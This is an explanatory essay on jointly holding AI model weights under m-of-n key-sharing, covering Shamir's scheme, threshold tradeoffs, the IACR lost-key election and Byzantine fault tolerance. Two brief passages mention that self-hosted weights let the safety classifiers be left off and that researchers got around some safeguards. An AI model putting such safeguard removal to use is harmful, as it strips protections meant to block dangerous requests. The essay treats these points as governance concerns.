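# Choosing m-of-n quorum thresholds for multinational custody of AI model weights

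## What states would hold jointly, and why

Multinational custody of AI model weights is a proposed arrangement in which several states jointly control a powerful AI model that none of them can unlock alone. The states keep the model encrypted and divide the decryption key among themselves so that any m of the n members can unlock it, but fewer than m cannot. This is usually called an "m-of-n" rule, and m is the threshold. A high threshold makes it harder for a few governments to secretly pool their pieces of the key and release the model (collusion), but it also lets fewer members block access by refusing to take part (withholding). The cryptography dates from 1979, but no group of states is known to hold a model this way.

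### Weights, and why the key is what gets divided

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the weights and the model's architecture together as the entire functioning model. Ordinary users send prompts over the internet and receive answers while the weights stay on the provider's machines, so the provider can filter a user's requests or stop serving that user.

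Someone with a readable copy of a model's weights can run the model without its provider. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from the US developer Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the version for general use, has much stronger safeguards. Some of those safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous requests. Someone running the weights themselves can leave the classifiers off.

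No one can recall a readable copy of the weights once it is out. Copying is easy and leaves the original in place, so a holder who returns one copy may have kept another. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, when the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway, and by 2000 the United States had largely dismantled the controls. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) mentions Eisenhower's early idea of an international "nuclear bank" with custody of fissile material. The popular nuclear analogy fails here because inspectors can weigh uranium and ship it home, but can't do either with a file. Any protection from joint custody therefore has to work before the weights are first decrypted.

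Encryption provides that protection with little effort, because the states need to keep only a small key secret instead of a large file of weights. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), a design for running models on small devices, assumes that an attacker can easily get the encrypted model and focuses entirely on protecting the key. The design uses authenticated encryption, which also detects tampering. Without it, an attacker might flip bits in the encrypted file, watch how the model's outputs change, and work back to the weights. Because encryption does not prevent deletion, each member state would want its own copy of the encrypted file.

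An encryption key is far smaller than the model weights it protects, which makes it easier to divide among states. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A modern encryption key is 32 bytes. In the standard method of dividing a secret, every piece is as large as the secret itself, so nine states dividing the weights directly would store about 25 terabytes between them and would have to rework all of it whenever membership changed. If they encrypt the weights once and divide only the key, each state's piece (its key share) is 32 bytes, short enough to write on an index card.

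### Shamir's scheme with five states

The standard method, devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and in general m points determine a curve of degree m−1. The method hides the secret in the curve and gives each state one point, so any m states can reconstruct the curve but m−1 cannot.

Take a 3-of-5 rule and let the secret key be the number 13. All arithmetic is modulo the prime 17, which means that after every step one keeps only the remainder on division by 17. (A real system uses a prime larger than any possible key, so upwards of 2²⁵⁶.) A dealer places the secret in the constant term of a polynomial and draws the other two coefficients at random from 0 to 16. Suppose the draw gives 10 and 5:

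f(x) = 13 + 10x + 5x² (mod 17)

The dealer evaluates this at x = 1 to 5, gives each state its own value, and destroys the polynomial.

| State | 13 + 10x + 5x² | Key share (remainder mod 17) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 11 |
| 2 | 53 | 2 |
| 3 | 88 | 3 |
| 4 | 133 | 14 |
| 5 | 188 | 1 |

To recover the key, three states multiply their shares by numbers that depend only on which states are taking part, add the results, and take the remainder after dividing by 17. The multiplier for state i is the product of j/(j−i) over each other state j in the group. For states 1, 2 and 3, the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1, so the sum is 3×11 − 3×2 + 1×3 = 30, which leaves remainder 13. States 3, 4 and 5 recover the same key. Their multipliers are 10, −15 and 6, so the sum is 30 − 210 + 6 = −174, and adding eleven 17s gives 13.

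Now suppose states 1 and 2 try it alone. They know the rule, the prime and their own shares. Writing s for the secret and a and b for the two random coefficients, they have two equations:

s + a + b = 11
s + 2a + 4b = 2

Eliminating a leaves s = 3 + 2b (mod 17). The pair does not know b, and as b runs through its 17 possible values, 3 + 2b takes every value from 0 to 16 exactly once. Each candidate secret therefore fits exactly one choice of coefficients, and the dealer was equally likely to make any of those choices. The two shares thus give the pair no information about the secret, and no amount of computing power changes this.

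If the shares were ordinary whole numbers instead of remainders, states 1 and 2 would hold 28 and 53. The same elimination would give s = 3 + 2b, so they would know that the secret is odd. Modulo 17, the equation does not reveal whether the secret is odd or even, because adding 17 to an odd number makes it even.

### Opening the model without assembling the key

Shamir's scheme as described exposes the whole key twice. The dealer sees it at the start, though protocols exist that let the members generate their shares jointly without a dealer. Later, whichever machine combines the shares holds the complete key in its memory. Whoever controls that machine can keep the key and then open anything it locks without anyone's consent.

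Threshold decryption removes the second problem. Each state keeps its key share and applies it to the encrypted file's header. It sends out only the result, called a decryption share, and a combiner merges the decryption shares.

In one common type of public-key encryption, the header contains a number c, and opening the file requires c¹³, where 13 is the secret key from the example above. In this system c¹⁷ = 1, so exponents wrap round at 17 just as the shares did. State 1 sends c¹¹, state 2 sends c² and state 3 sends c³. The combiner raises these to the powers 3, −3 and 1 and multiplies the results to get c³⁰, which equals c¹³. It can then open the file without ever having seen the number 13. Anyone could find 13 by trial in an example this small, but at realistic sizes there is no publicly known way to recover the exponent on today's computers.

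In practice c¹³ would unlock a short file key, and the file key would unlock the weights. So the gain is narrower than it may sound. The file key still arrives somewhere in readable form, and whoever receives it can copy it and keep that one model open for good. What survives is the members' shared key. When the developer encrypts next year's model to the same public key, opening it takes a fresh quorum, that is, a new group of key-holders large enough to act. With a rebuilt key, the first decryption could settle all the later ones. (Neither method by itself catches a state that sends a false share, which is the job of publicly verifiable secret sharing.)

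### The cut-off of June 2026

Until recently, the case for holding weights rather than renting access rested on the hypothetical risk that a supplier's government would restrict access. On 12 June 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed an individual licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country, or to transfer either model to a "foreign person" anywhere. The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It applied until further notice, and violations carried criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick gave no reason for it. Bloomberg reported these terms from a copy of the letter, in an article News Times carried as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

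Lutnick relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on rules against military-intelligence use by countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for extending those grounds to every foreign person in every country. It also notes that the department had told companies for years that remote access to cloud software was not an export. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, testified to Congress that other agencies did not review the order first and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

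According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so that evening it switched both models off for everyone, Americans included. Its older models stayed available. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. It said that much weaker models could do everything the report described, though it is not a neutral source on that point. Who was right about the safeguards makes little difference to a foreign government, because it had no part in the decision either way.

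On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored that model to some US organisations. The department withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, eighteen days after the controls began, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day.

The cutoff affected allies. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had opened Project Glasswing, its programme of restricted access for cyber defenders, to European bodies including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency only on 2 June. They lost access ten days later. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, told Fortune (2026) that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost Fable 5. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that "it is never a good idea to have one option," in remarks quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk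 of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

### From dependency to joint custody

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) had made this argument seven months earlier. By its figures, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, so a country such as Sweden or Canada is unlikely to keep up alone. It can adopt American or Chinese systems and become dependent on a supplier that can copy its data, hold back the best capabilities or threaten "a full cut-off". Or it can limit its use of those systems and fall behind economically and militarily. Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, researchers and data to build their own frontier models, with guaranteed access for every member.

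The memo is much less definite about what would secure the guarantee. It leaves the founding members to decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly, and assumes licences for illustration. It does not discuss dividing keys. It suggests that a multinational project would find blanket withholding hard to sustain because its members have different interests. That is a plausible political prediction, but the partnership could still revoke any licence it granted. An m-of-n rule turns the same idea into a mechanism, because a member who wants to cut the others off must find enough other members to refuse along with it.

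The history of satellite navigation suggests that states might go to this trouble over an eighteen-day interruption. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Europe, Russia and China built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars, just because the United States might deny them GPS in a crisis. Even close allies did not fully trust American assurances. On this view, joint custody is a cheaper answer to the same distrust, since a state with a key share and a copy of the ciphertext depends less on anyone's assurances.

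A still cheaper option is to use open-weight models like Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. These need no threshold and are good enough for many purposes. Abecassis and colleagues reply that open models trail the best closed ones, and that governments will press developers to stop publishing weights as models become more dangerous. If they are right, joint custody is useful for the most capable models, which states want to be sure of having but do not want everyone to have. The wish to limit access also explains why members would not each take a readable copy. Nine readable copies would give thieves nine targets, and any one government could leak the model on its own.

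The members must first receive the model, and the law on transferring it is less favourable to them than the law on remote access. According to the Harvard Law Review, a user abroad who receives a model's answer probably has not received an export, but handing over the weights probably does count as a release of technology. A developer's home government could therefore block the initial transfer, but it could not undo the transfer once the ciphertext and the shares were abroad.

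### What no threshold governs

An m-of-n rule controls access to the weights only through the divided key. There may be other routes, most obviously through the developer. Training produces unencrypted weights, and someone has to hold them in that form to encrypt them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that building a large model takes many teams and leaves many people with access to its weights. If the developer keeps a working copy or a forgotten backup, it can run or sell the model without any key-holder's approval, and a thief could steal that copy. A treaty can require the developer to delete its copies, but splitting the key provides no way to verify that it has done so.

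The value of joint custody therefore depends on the model. If the developer keeps serving a commercial model to customers, joint custody gives the members availability, meaning they can get the model when they are entitled to it, but almost no added confidentiality. Meeting the threshold can become the only way to access the model if the members also control its training, but not otherwise.

Running the model also exposes the weights to theft. A chip ordinarily has to work on them in readable form, so someone might extract them at any data centre that runs the model. Special hardware can reduce this risk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes encrypting weights so that only particular chips, each with a private key sealed inside, can decrypt and run them, but warns that this is unlikely to survive physical attacks on the chips unless manufacturers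 harden them substantially. A host government has the chips on its own territory and no time limit for attacking them. Specialists consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked protecting weights at runtime fourth in importance among the field's tasks still to be done, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. For now, a quorum that votes to decrypt the weights is also deciding whose territory and hardware to trust.

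Even if nobody steals a model's weights, a user can partly copy the model through distillation, which means asking it a massive number of questions and training another model on the replies. Limits on use can slow this down, but a threshold on the key cannot, because the weights have already been decrypted by the time the model is answering questions.

A decrypted model is useless without machines to run it, which in practice, as Abecassis and colleagues note, means processors from American companies. Holding key shares gives a state neither those processors nor a claim on the next model.

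### Nine states and a six-of-nine rule

The running example is nine states that hold one model under a six-of-nine rule. The figures follow Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which suggests nine founding members and decryption only if two-thirds agree. Each state has one key share and its own copy of the encrypted weights. In Shamir's scheme, the dealer would draw a curve of degree five, so that any six shares determine it and five reveal nothing about the key.

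If these nine states had held Fable 5 in June 2026, Lutnick's letter would still have ended Anthropic's service. If the United States had been a member, it could also have refused to contribute its share. Any six of the other eight members could still have decrypted the model and run it on whatever machines they had. Stopping them would have taken three more refusals, because the smallest blocking coalition, a group whose refusal prevents decryption, has n−m+1 members, here four. But the same six could also have decrypted the model over American objections for a worse purpose than keeping hospitals running, since the rule requires only enough shares, whatever the purpose.

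## How the threshold trades confidentiality against availability

If the nine members raised their threshold from six to seven, seven states instead of six would have to conspire to leak the weights, but three refusals instead of four would be enough to deny everyone access. The members can calculate this tradeoff before they sign an agreement.

### How many states can leak and how many can block

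Any m key-holders can leak the weights. Blocking access takes n−m+1 refusals, because with any fewer, at least m key-holders remain and can still decrypt the weights.

Under an m-of-n threshold, it takes at least m states to leak the weights and at least n−m+1 to block their use. These two numbers always add up to n+1. With nine states they total ten, so raising the threshold by one means a leak takes one more state and a block takes one fewer. Both numbers can rise only if the membership grows. For a leak and a block to each take at least six states, the group needs eleven members.

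The counts do not show how likely either failure is. Suppose each state has a 10% chance of being willing to join a secret decryption at some point during the agreement, and a 10% chance of refusing a legitimate request. Suppose also that each state decides independently of the others. The chance that exactly k of the nine would collude is then

C(9,k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁹⁻ᵏ

where C(9,k) is the number of ways to pick k states out of nine. For k = 6 this is 84 × 0.000001 × 0.729, or about 0.0061%. Adding the much smaller chances for seven, eight and nine states gives 0.0064%, the chance of a leak under six-of-nine. The same formula, summed from four upwards, gives a 0.83% chance that enough states refuse to block a request.

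| Threshold m | States needed to leak | States needed to block | Chance of a leak | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 61% | 0.0000001% |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 23% | 0.000008% |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 5.3% | 0.0003% |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.83% | 0.0064% |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.089% | 0.089% |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.0064% | 0.83% |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 0.0003% | 5.3% |
| 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.000008% | 23% |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 0.0000001% | 61% |

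A six-of-nine threshold heavily favours confidentiality, with a block about 130 times as likely as a leak. Unanimity would fail 61% of the time, even though each state is 90% reliable, because all nine must participate at once.

The 10% figures are illustrations, since no one has measured either. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because allies tend to act together. The calculation probably overstates the danger of a leak relative to a block, because four states can block a request for unrelated reasons, without coordinating. Six states willing to collude would have to find one another in secret, and each approach to an unwilling government risks exposing the plot.

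### Putting a price on each failure

To choose between thresholds, the members also need to know how bad each failure would be. The natural rule is to pick the m that minimises

(cost of a leak × chance of a leak) + (cost of a denial × chance of a denial)

Only the ratio of the two losses affects the choice. The next table sets the loss from one denial at 100 units and uses the 10% figures to show the expected loss of each threshold at three ratios.

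| Threshold m | Leak costs the same as a denial | Leak costs 100 times as much | Leak costs 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.84 | 83 | 833 |
| 5 | **0.18** | 9.0 | 89 |
| 6 | 0.84 | **1.5** | 7.3 |
| 7 | 5.3 | 5.3 | **5.6** |
| 8 | 23 | 23 | 23 |

The best threshold is five-of-nine when a leak and a loss of access are equally harmful, six-of-nine when a leak is 100 times as harmful, and seven-of-nine when it is 1,000 times as harmful. In the last case, six-of-nine is only a little worse than seven-of-nine, but five-of-nine is about sixteen times worse.

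There is a quicker way to find where the answer changes. Raising the threshold from m to m+1 prevents a leak only if exactly m states would have colluded, and it adds a block only if exactly n−m states refuse. The increase is worth making when the cost ratio is higher than

(chance that exactly n−m refuse) ÷ (chance that exactly m collude)

Raising the threshold from five to six is worthwhile if a leak would be more than 9 times as bad as a loss of access (0.744% divided by 0.0827%). The break-even ratio is 729 for the step from six to seven and 59,049 for the step from seven to eight. Six-of-nine is therefore the best rule for any ratio between 9 and 729. Nobody can say precisely how much worse a leak would be, but a government that puts the ratio at 20 and one that puts it at 500 can still agree on the threshold.

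They would also have to agree on the probabilities, and there the answer is less stable.

| Chance a state would collude | Chance a state would refuse | Best m, equal costs | Best m, leak 100 times as costly | Best m, leak 1,000 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 5% | 5% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 20% | 20% | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 1% | 10% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 10% | 1% | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 10% | 30% | 4 | 5 | 6 |
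| 30% | 10% | 6 | 8 | 9 |

Halving or doubling both figures together moves the best threshold by one at most, but it moves further when the two figures differ. If a state is ten times as likely to refuse as to collude, the best threshold is four or five, and rises to six only when a leak is more than 600,000 times as harmful as a denial. This case matters because refusing seems much easier for a government than colluding. A government can refuse openly, give a reason and change its mind next month, whereas joining a secret decryption breaks a treaty permanently. In the bottom row, which is an extreme in the other direction, the best threshold can be unanimity, even though a refusal by any one of the nine states would then shut everyone out. However, states that distrust each other this much would probably do better not to hold the model together.

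The best threshold also depends on the number of requests, because the 10% chance of refusal applies to each request while the 10% chance of collusion covers the whole agreement. Suppose the members expect to make twenty requests during the agreement, and a leak would do 100 times as much harm as one denial. The leak would then do only five times as much harm as twenty denials. Since five is below the break-even figure of 9, the best rule falls from six-of-nine to five-of-nine. A group that plans to open many successive models should therefore accept a lower threshold than one that wants an emergency reserve it may never use, unless the harm from a leak also grows with the number of models.

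In theory, adding members reduces the risk of both a leak and a block. With eleven states and a threshold of six, each has a chance of about 0.03%, a third of the figure for five-of-nine. This holds only if the two new members are as reliable and as independent as the first nine.

### Buchanan and Tullock's optimal majority

Economists studied a similar trade-off in voting rules long before anyone applied it to keys. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), mainly in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group a rational individual would require to agree before the group could act. Of the two kinds of cost this individual faces, external costs are the harms that other people's decisions impose on someone who did not consent to them. These fall as the required majority grows, because fewer people are left outside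 it, and they reach zero at unanimity, where everyone has a veto.

Decision-making costs, meaning the time and effort it takes to reach agreement, rise with the required majority. If these were the only costs, the best arrangement would be to let one person decide. Buchanan and Tullock argued in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that these costs are the only rational economic reason to accept less than unanimity. Dougherty, Edward and Ragan (2015) likewise note that, on this theory, unanimity would be the best rule if reaching agreement took almost no time or effort. Otherwise, the best majority is the one that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

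Key custody involves a similar tradeoff. A leak harms every member that took no part in it, and a higher threshold makes a leak less likely. A one-of-nine threshold makes access almost certain, just as having a single decision-maker makes decisions easy to reach. In both settings, the best rule usually lies between requiring one member and requiring all of them, and the theory gives no special status to a simple majority or two-thirds.

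The comparison is weaker under unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock's external costs vanish there because everyone who could suffer has a veto. Nine-of-nine gives a veto only to members, and a leak that all nine governments approved could harm other countries just as much. Laws are also passed in public and can be repealed by a later majority, whereas six states may leak the weights secretly and can never take them back. Both differences are reasons to treat a leak as more harmful than an analogy with ordinary legislation would suggest.

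Denial does not fit decision-making costs very well either, because those are the costs of reaching an agreement and a denial happens when agreement fails. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock treated a group's failure to act together, when acting would have brought benefits, as a missed opportunity and therefore an external cost. By that definition, custody has an external cost that rises with the threshold, so the simple model of one falling curve and one rising curve no longer applies. The cost rule above avoids this problem by putting every denial into a single term, though it leaves out what a reluctant member might demand in exchange for its share.

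Their theory is most useful as a reminder to ask whose costs are counted. They considered one individual choosing a constitution, but nine governments doing the same calculation would get different answers. A member with strong models of its own loses little when the others block access, so it may put the cost ratio at 1,000 and want seven-of-nine. A member that relies on the shared model for its hospitals might put the ratio at 5 and want five-of-nine. Both calculations are correct, and no formula will settle the disagreement.

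Voting theory also assumes that anyone who votes no could have voted yes, but a key-holder that has lost its share cannot vote yes.

### The cryptologists who lost a key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the main academic conferences in cryptography, unintentionally demonstrated this in 2025. According to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), a survey of electronic voting, the association had elected its board members every year since 2010 with Helios, a web-based system that encrypts each ballot. The 2025 election was for three director and four officer posts, with voting open from 17 October to 16 November (IACR, 2025).

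The three trustees on IACR's election committee each held part of the decryption key, and all three had to contribute before anyone could read the result (a 3-of-3 rule). Collusion would require all three trustees, but the absence of any one would block the count. IACR chose this rule to stop any two trustees from colluding to determine the outcome or read individual votes, according to its announcement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025).

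Two trustees uploaded their decryption shares. The third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his private key, in what IACR called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". IACR could not read the result and cancelled the election. Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* reports that IACR started a new vote on 21 November with the same voters and candidates. Yung resigned as a trustee, and IACR adopted a 2-of-3 rule and promised clearer written procedures for handling keys. The second vote evidently succeeded, since IACR now lists officers with terms running from 2026 to 2028.

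The risk was well known. A year earlier, Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira had pointed out in *REACTIVE* that requiring every key is more fragile than having a single key, because losing any one of them prevents the count. They explained that election organisers do it anyway because each trustee can generate a key separately with about a dozen lines of code, which a knowledgeable trustee can check on the spot. A true threshold scheme needs several rounds of secret messages between trustees, and its code is long enough that even an expert might be uncomfortable reviewing it during the ceremony. Participants in Security Cryptography Whatever's podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025) noted that Helios did not yet support a 2-of-3 rule, although other voting systems did. The software's limits may therefore have influenced the choice of threshold as much as any weighing of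 risks did.

heise online's *WTF* inferred that the cryptologists had considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. That was not necessarily foolish. Suppose IACR's experience is typical, with one lost key in sixteen annual elections and three trustees each time. Each trustee would then have about a 2% chance of losing a key in any election. If each also had a 1% chance of being willing to collude, the break-even formula favours 3-of-3 only when a breach of ballot secrecy is more than about 190 times as costly as a rerun. But a rerun is cheap. It cost the association a month and some embarrassment, while no one can make an exposed ballot secret again. The original rule was defensible on those assumptions, though only just, and a 5% chance of collusion would have made it much easier to defend.

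The new rule gives up the protection IACR originally wanted, since any two trustees can now collude. Commenters on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, noticed this, and one, Clive Robinson, suggested 3-of-5 instead. Under that rule, a leak still takes three trustees, but the votes can still be counted if any two keys are lost. A larger membership again helps, though adding two states to a treaty is far harder than adding two trustees to a committee.

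### Lost shares and refused shares

A lost share and a refused one are equally unavailable when the key is needed, but a government can reverse its refusal, while a loss is permanent. Under six-of-nine, one loss reduces the number of refusals needed to block access from four to three. If each state has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance of a block rises from 0.83% to 3.8%. It reaches 15% after a second loss and 47% after a third, because all six remaining states must then agree. A fourth loss makes the key unrecoverable. A leak still requires six shares, but a stranger who finds a missing share could contribute it to one.

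Accidents fit the assumption of independence better than political decisions do. If each state has a 2% chance of losing its share, nine-of-nine would fail about 17% of the time from accidents alone, while six-of-nine would fail about one time in 54,000. Even accidents are not fully independent, however. Benaloh and colleagues observe that trustees typically all use identical software, and a fault in that software could destroy several shares at once.

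Members can also adopt safeguards that protect against the loss of a share but not against a member's refusal to use it. The simplest is for each state to back up its own share, though Benaloh and colleagues warn that backups create new opportunities for theft. They also describe an arrangement in which three trustees sit round a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two trustees then have all three keys, which turns a 3-of-3 rule into 2-of-3.

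Copying shares works badly for nine states. If each state under a nine-of-nine rule gave a copy of its share to the next state in a ring, five well-placed states would hold all nine shares and could leak the weights. Yet two neighbouring states could block access, because no one else would have the share they had in common. An ordinary five-of-nine rule also lets five states leak the weights, but blocking access takes five states rather than two.

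Resharing is a better remedy. As long as six shares survive, the members can replace all the old shares with nine new ones for the same key, which restores the original margin. But they have to notice the loss in time, and the IACR discovered its missing key only when it needed it. Regular rehearsals, in which every state helps decrypt a worthless test file, would reveal most losses in time to repair them. They would reveal little about refusals, since a government that cooperates in a rehearsal may still refuse when the real model is at stake.

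The IACR could recover from its mistake because the voters could vote again. States that lost four shares could recover the model only if the developer had kept a copy.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a trustee has lost a key share or is refusing to use it. The public election page showed that two trustees had contributed and one had not, but not why. People accepted that Yung had lost his key largely because he had nothing to gain from losing it. A government that wants to block access without taking the blame has an obvious reason to claim it lost its share. That excuse would be harder to believe if the government had used the same share in a rehearsal the week before.

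## What fault-tolerance theory says about safe thresholds

No one knows how likely a government is to collude or refuse, so any threshold chosen from such probabilities is based on guesses. Computer scientists who design reliable systems usually avoid guessing by assuming that any participants, up to f of them, will misbehave, and asking whether the system still works whatever those f do. They call a fault "Byzantine" if the participant might do anything, such as lie, stay silent or plot with others.

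### The problem of the Byzantine generals

The name comes from a story in Lamport, Shostak and Pease's 1982 paper, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*. Several generals, some of them traitors, are camped around a city and can communicate only by messenger. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. All the loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

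Three generals cannot guarantee that the loyal ones will follow the same plan if one is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the other lieutenant reports an order to retreat. Either the commander sent two different orders or the other lieutenant is lying, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. Since the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant has to attack. But if the commander did send two orders, the other lieutenant reasons the same way and retreats, so two loyal generals do different things. Lamport and colleagues showed that coping with f traitors takes at least 3f+1 generals. Nine states could therefore cope with two traitors but would need a tenth state to cope with three.

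The 3f+1 bound does not automatically support a two-thirds rule, such as six-of-nine, for custody of model weights. The generals need to agree on an order and have no secret to protect. The bound also depends on traitors being able to misreport what they heard. If the generals sign their messages and no one can forge a signature, the lieutenants can catch a commander who sends conflicting orders by comparing the orders they received. Governments can easily sign their messages, and Lamport and colleagues give a method for signed messages that works with any number of traitors.

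### How many colluders and withholders a threshold can survive

Suppose that at most c of the n states might collude, and at most w might withhold or lose their shares. The colluders cannot decrypt the weights if m is greater than c. The other states can still decrypt them if m is no greater than n−w. Some threshold meets both conditions only if

c + w < n

The members will often suspect the same governments of both collusion and withholding, since a hostile government might refuse one request and later join a secret decryption. If any f states might do either, c and w both equal f, and the condition becomes 2f < n, or n ≥ 2f+1. The threshold must then be at least f+1 and at most n−f.

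| Hostile states (f) | Thresholds that survive them, with nine members |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 8 |
| 2 | 3 to 7 |
| 3 | 4 to 6 |
| 4 | 5 only |

Six-of-nine is the highest threshold that survives three hostile states. Five-of-nine is the only one that survives four.

These bounds assume that whoever combines the shares can recognise a false one and that messages arrive by a known deadline, but either assumption could fail.

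### False shares

A state can do more harm by sending a false share than by sending none. Tompa and Woll (1988) showed in *How To Share a Secret with Cheaters* that a single cheater can learn the correct secret while making the others reconstruct a wrong one.

In the 3-of-5 example, the secret is 13, states 1, 2 and 3 have the shares 11, 2 and 3, and the multipliers are 3, −3 and 1. State 1 wants the result to be one too low, so it lowers its share by a third, which is 6 modulo 17 because 3 × 6 = 18 leaves remainder 1. It therefore announces 5 instead of 11, and the sum is 15 − 6 + 3 = 12. The other two states compute 12 as the secret, while state 1 adds one and gets 13. State 1 needed to know which states were taking part, but not their shares.

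Extra shares can reveal which share is false. If all five states contribute, the announced shares are 5, 2, 3, 14 and 1. The true parabola passes through four of these five points. Any other parabola meets the true one at most twice, so it can pass through at most two honest points and the false one. The parabola that passes through four points must therefore be the true one, and the point it misses is the false share.

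This is the same problem as correcting errors in a Reed–Solomon code, which is how a CD player copes with scratches. *On sharing secrets and Reed-Solomon codes* pointed out the connection, and Cevallos, Fehr and colleagues, in *Unconditionally-Secure Robust Secret Sharing with Compact Shares*, give the general condition. In the notation used here, correcting e false shares requires

n ≥ m + 2e

Any two candidate curves that each miss at most e of the n points must share at least n−2e of those points. If n−2e is at least m, the two curves are the same.

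If the combiner can check each share on arrival, for instance with the proofs that publicly verifiable secret sharing provides, it can discard the false ones and needs only m good ones. With e false shares, recovery then requires n ≥ m+e. A six-of-nine scheme has three spare shares. Each missing share or recognised false share uses up one of them, while each unrecognised false share uses up two. Six-of-nine therefore tolerates three false shares with verification but only one without it.

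The 3f+1 bound from the Byzantine generals problem can reappear here for a different reason. If the members set m = f+1, the lowest threshold that stops f colluders, and the same f states might all send false shares, then they need n ≥ 3f+1 without share verification, or n ≥ 2f+1 with it.

The stricter limit matters less when the model is encrypted. Cevallos and colleagues describe schemes that try every group of m shares until one passes a test, and note that the running time grows exponentially with the number of participants. But nine states form only 84 groups of six, which a computer could try almost instantly. Authenticated encryption provides the test, because a wrong key will not open the file. The combiner can find six true shares as long as at least six of the nine are true, though proving to anyone else which state lied is harder.

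### Late shares and contradictory orders

Deadlines are harder to guarantee. Lamport and colleagues noted that a system can detect a missing message only by waiting for a fixed time, which requires a known maximum delay and roughly synchronized clocks. A treaty could give each state 48 hours to respond. But a government might miss the deadline because its cabinet could not meet or someone had cut its cables, and the other members could not tell this from a quiet refusal.

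For decryption alone, late shares only delay the result. A combiner with five valid shares can wait for a sixth without knowing why the other states are silent. If the members need the model by a fixed date, however, slow states count as withholders. With f hostile states and up to f honest ones running late, w rises to 2f. The condition c + w < n then becomes 3f < n, so n must again be at least 3f+1.

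Delay causes more trouble with orders. An honest key-holder will contribute its share only if the agreement authorises the decryption, so the members need a way to issue orders that authorise decryptions, cancel authorisations and change the membership. Suppose an order takes effect once six of the nine states sign it, and states 4, 5 and 6 are hostile. They sign an order with states 1, 2 and 3 to expel state 9, and another with states 7, 8 and 9 to expel state 1. If messages between the two honest groups are slow, each group believes its own order is the only one. Each could then reshare the key among its own list of members, leaving two rival groups able to decrypt the model, with the hostile states in both.

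*Byzantine quorum systems* (Malkhi and Reiter, 1998) shows how to prevent this kind of conflict for data copied across many computers. Two quorums of m members have 2m places but only n states to fill them, so they share at least 2m−n members. If this overlap is greater than f, the number of hostile states, it includes at least one honest state, which will refuse to sign the second order. Two quorums under six-of-nine share at least three states, so the rule prevents contradictory orders when two states are hostile but not when three are. Requiring seven signatures raises the minimum overlap to five, but three hostile states could then block every order by refusing to sign.

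Any two quorums share at least 2m−n members, and this overlap must exceed f, the number of hostile states, to prevent contradictory orders. To keep those f states from blocking every order, m must be no more than n−f. Both conditions can hold only if n is greater than 3f, which is the same bound as in the Byzantine generals problem, even though every order here is signed. Without signatures, Malkhi and Reiter require an overlap of at least 2f+1 and a total membership greater than 4f. Six-of-nine would then tolerate only one hostile state.

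If deadlines were reliable, the members could manage without the overlap. Each state would forward every signed order to all the others and act only if no contradictory order arrived in time. With f hostile states, the signed-message method of Lamport and colleagues may need f+1 rounds of forwarding. At 48 hours a round, protection against three hostile states would take eight days, which is a long time in an emergency.

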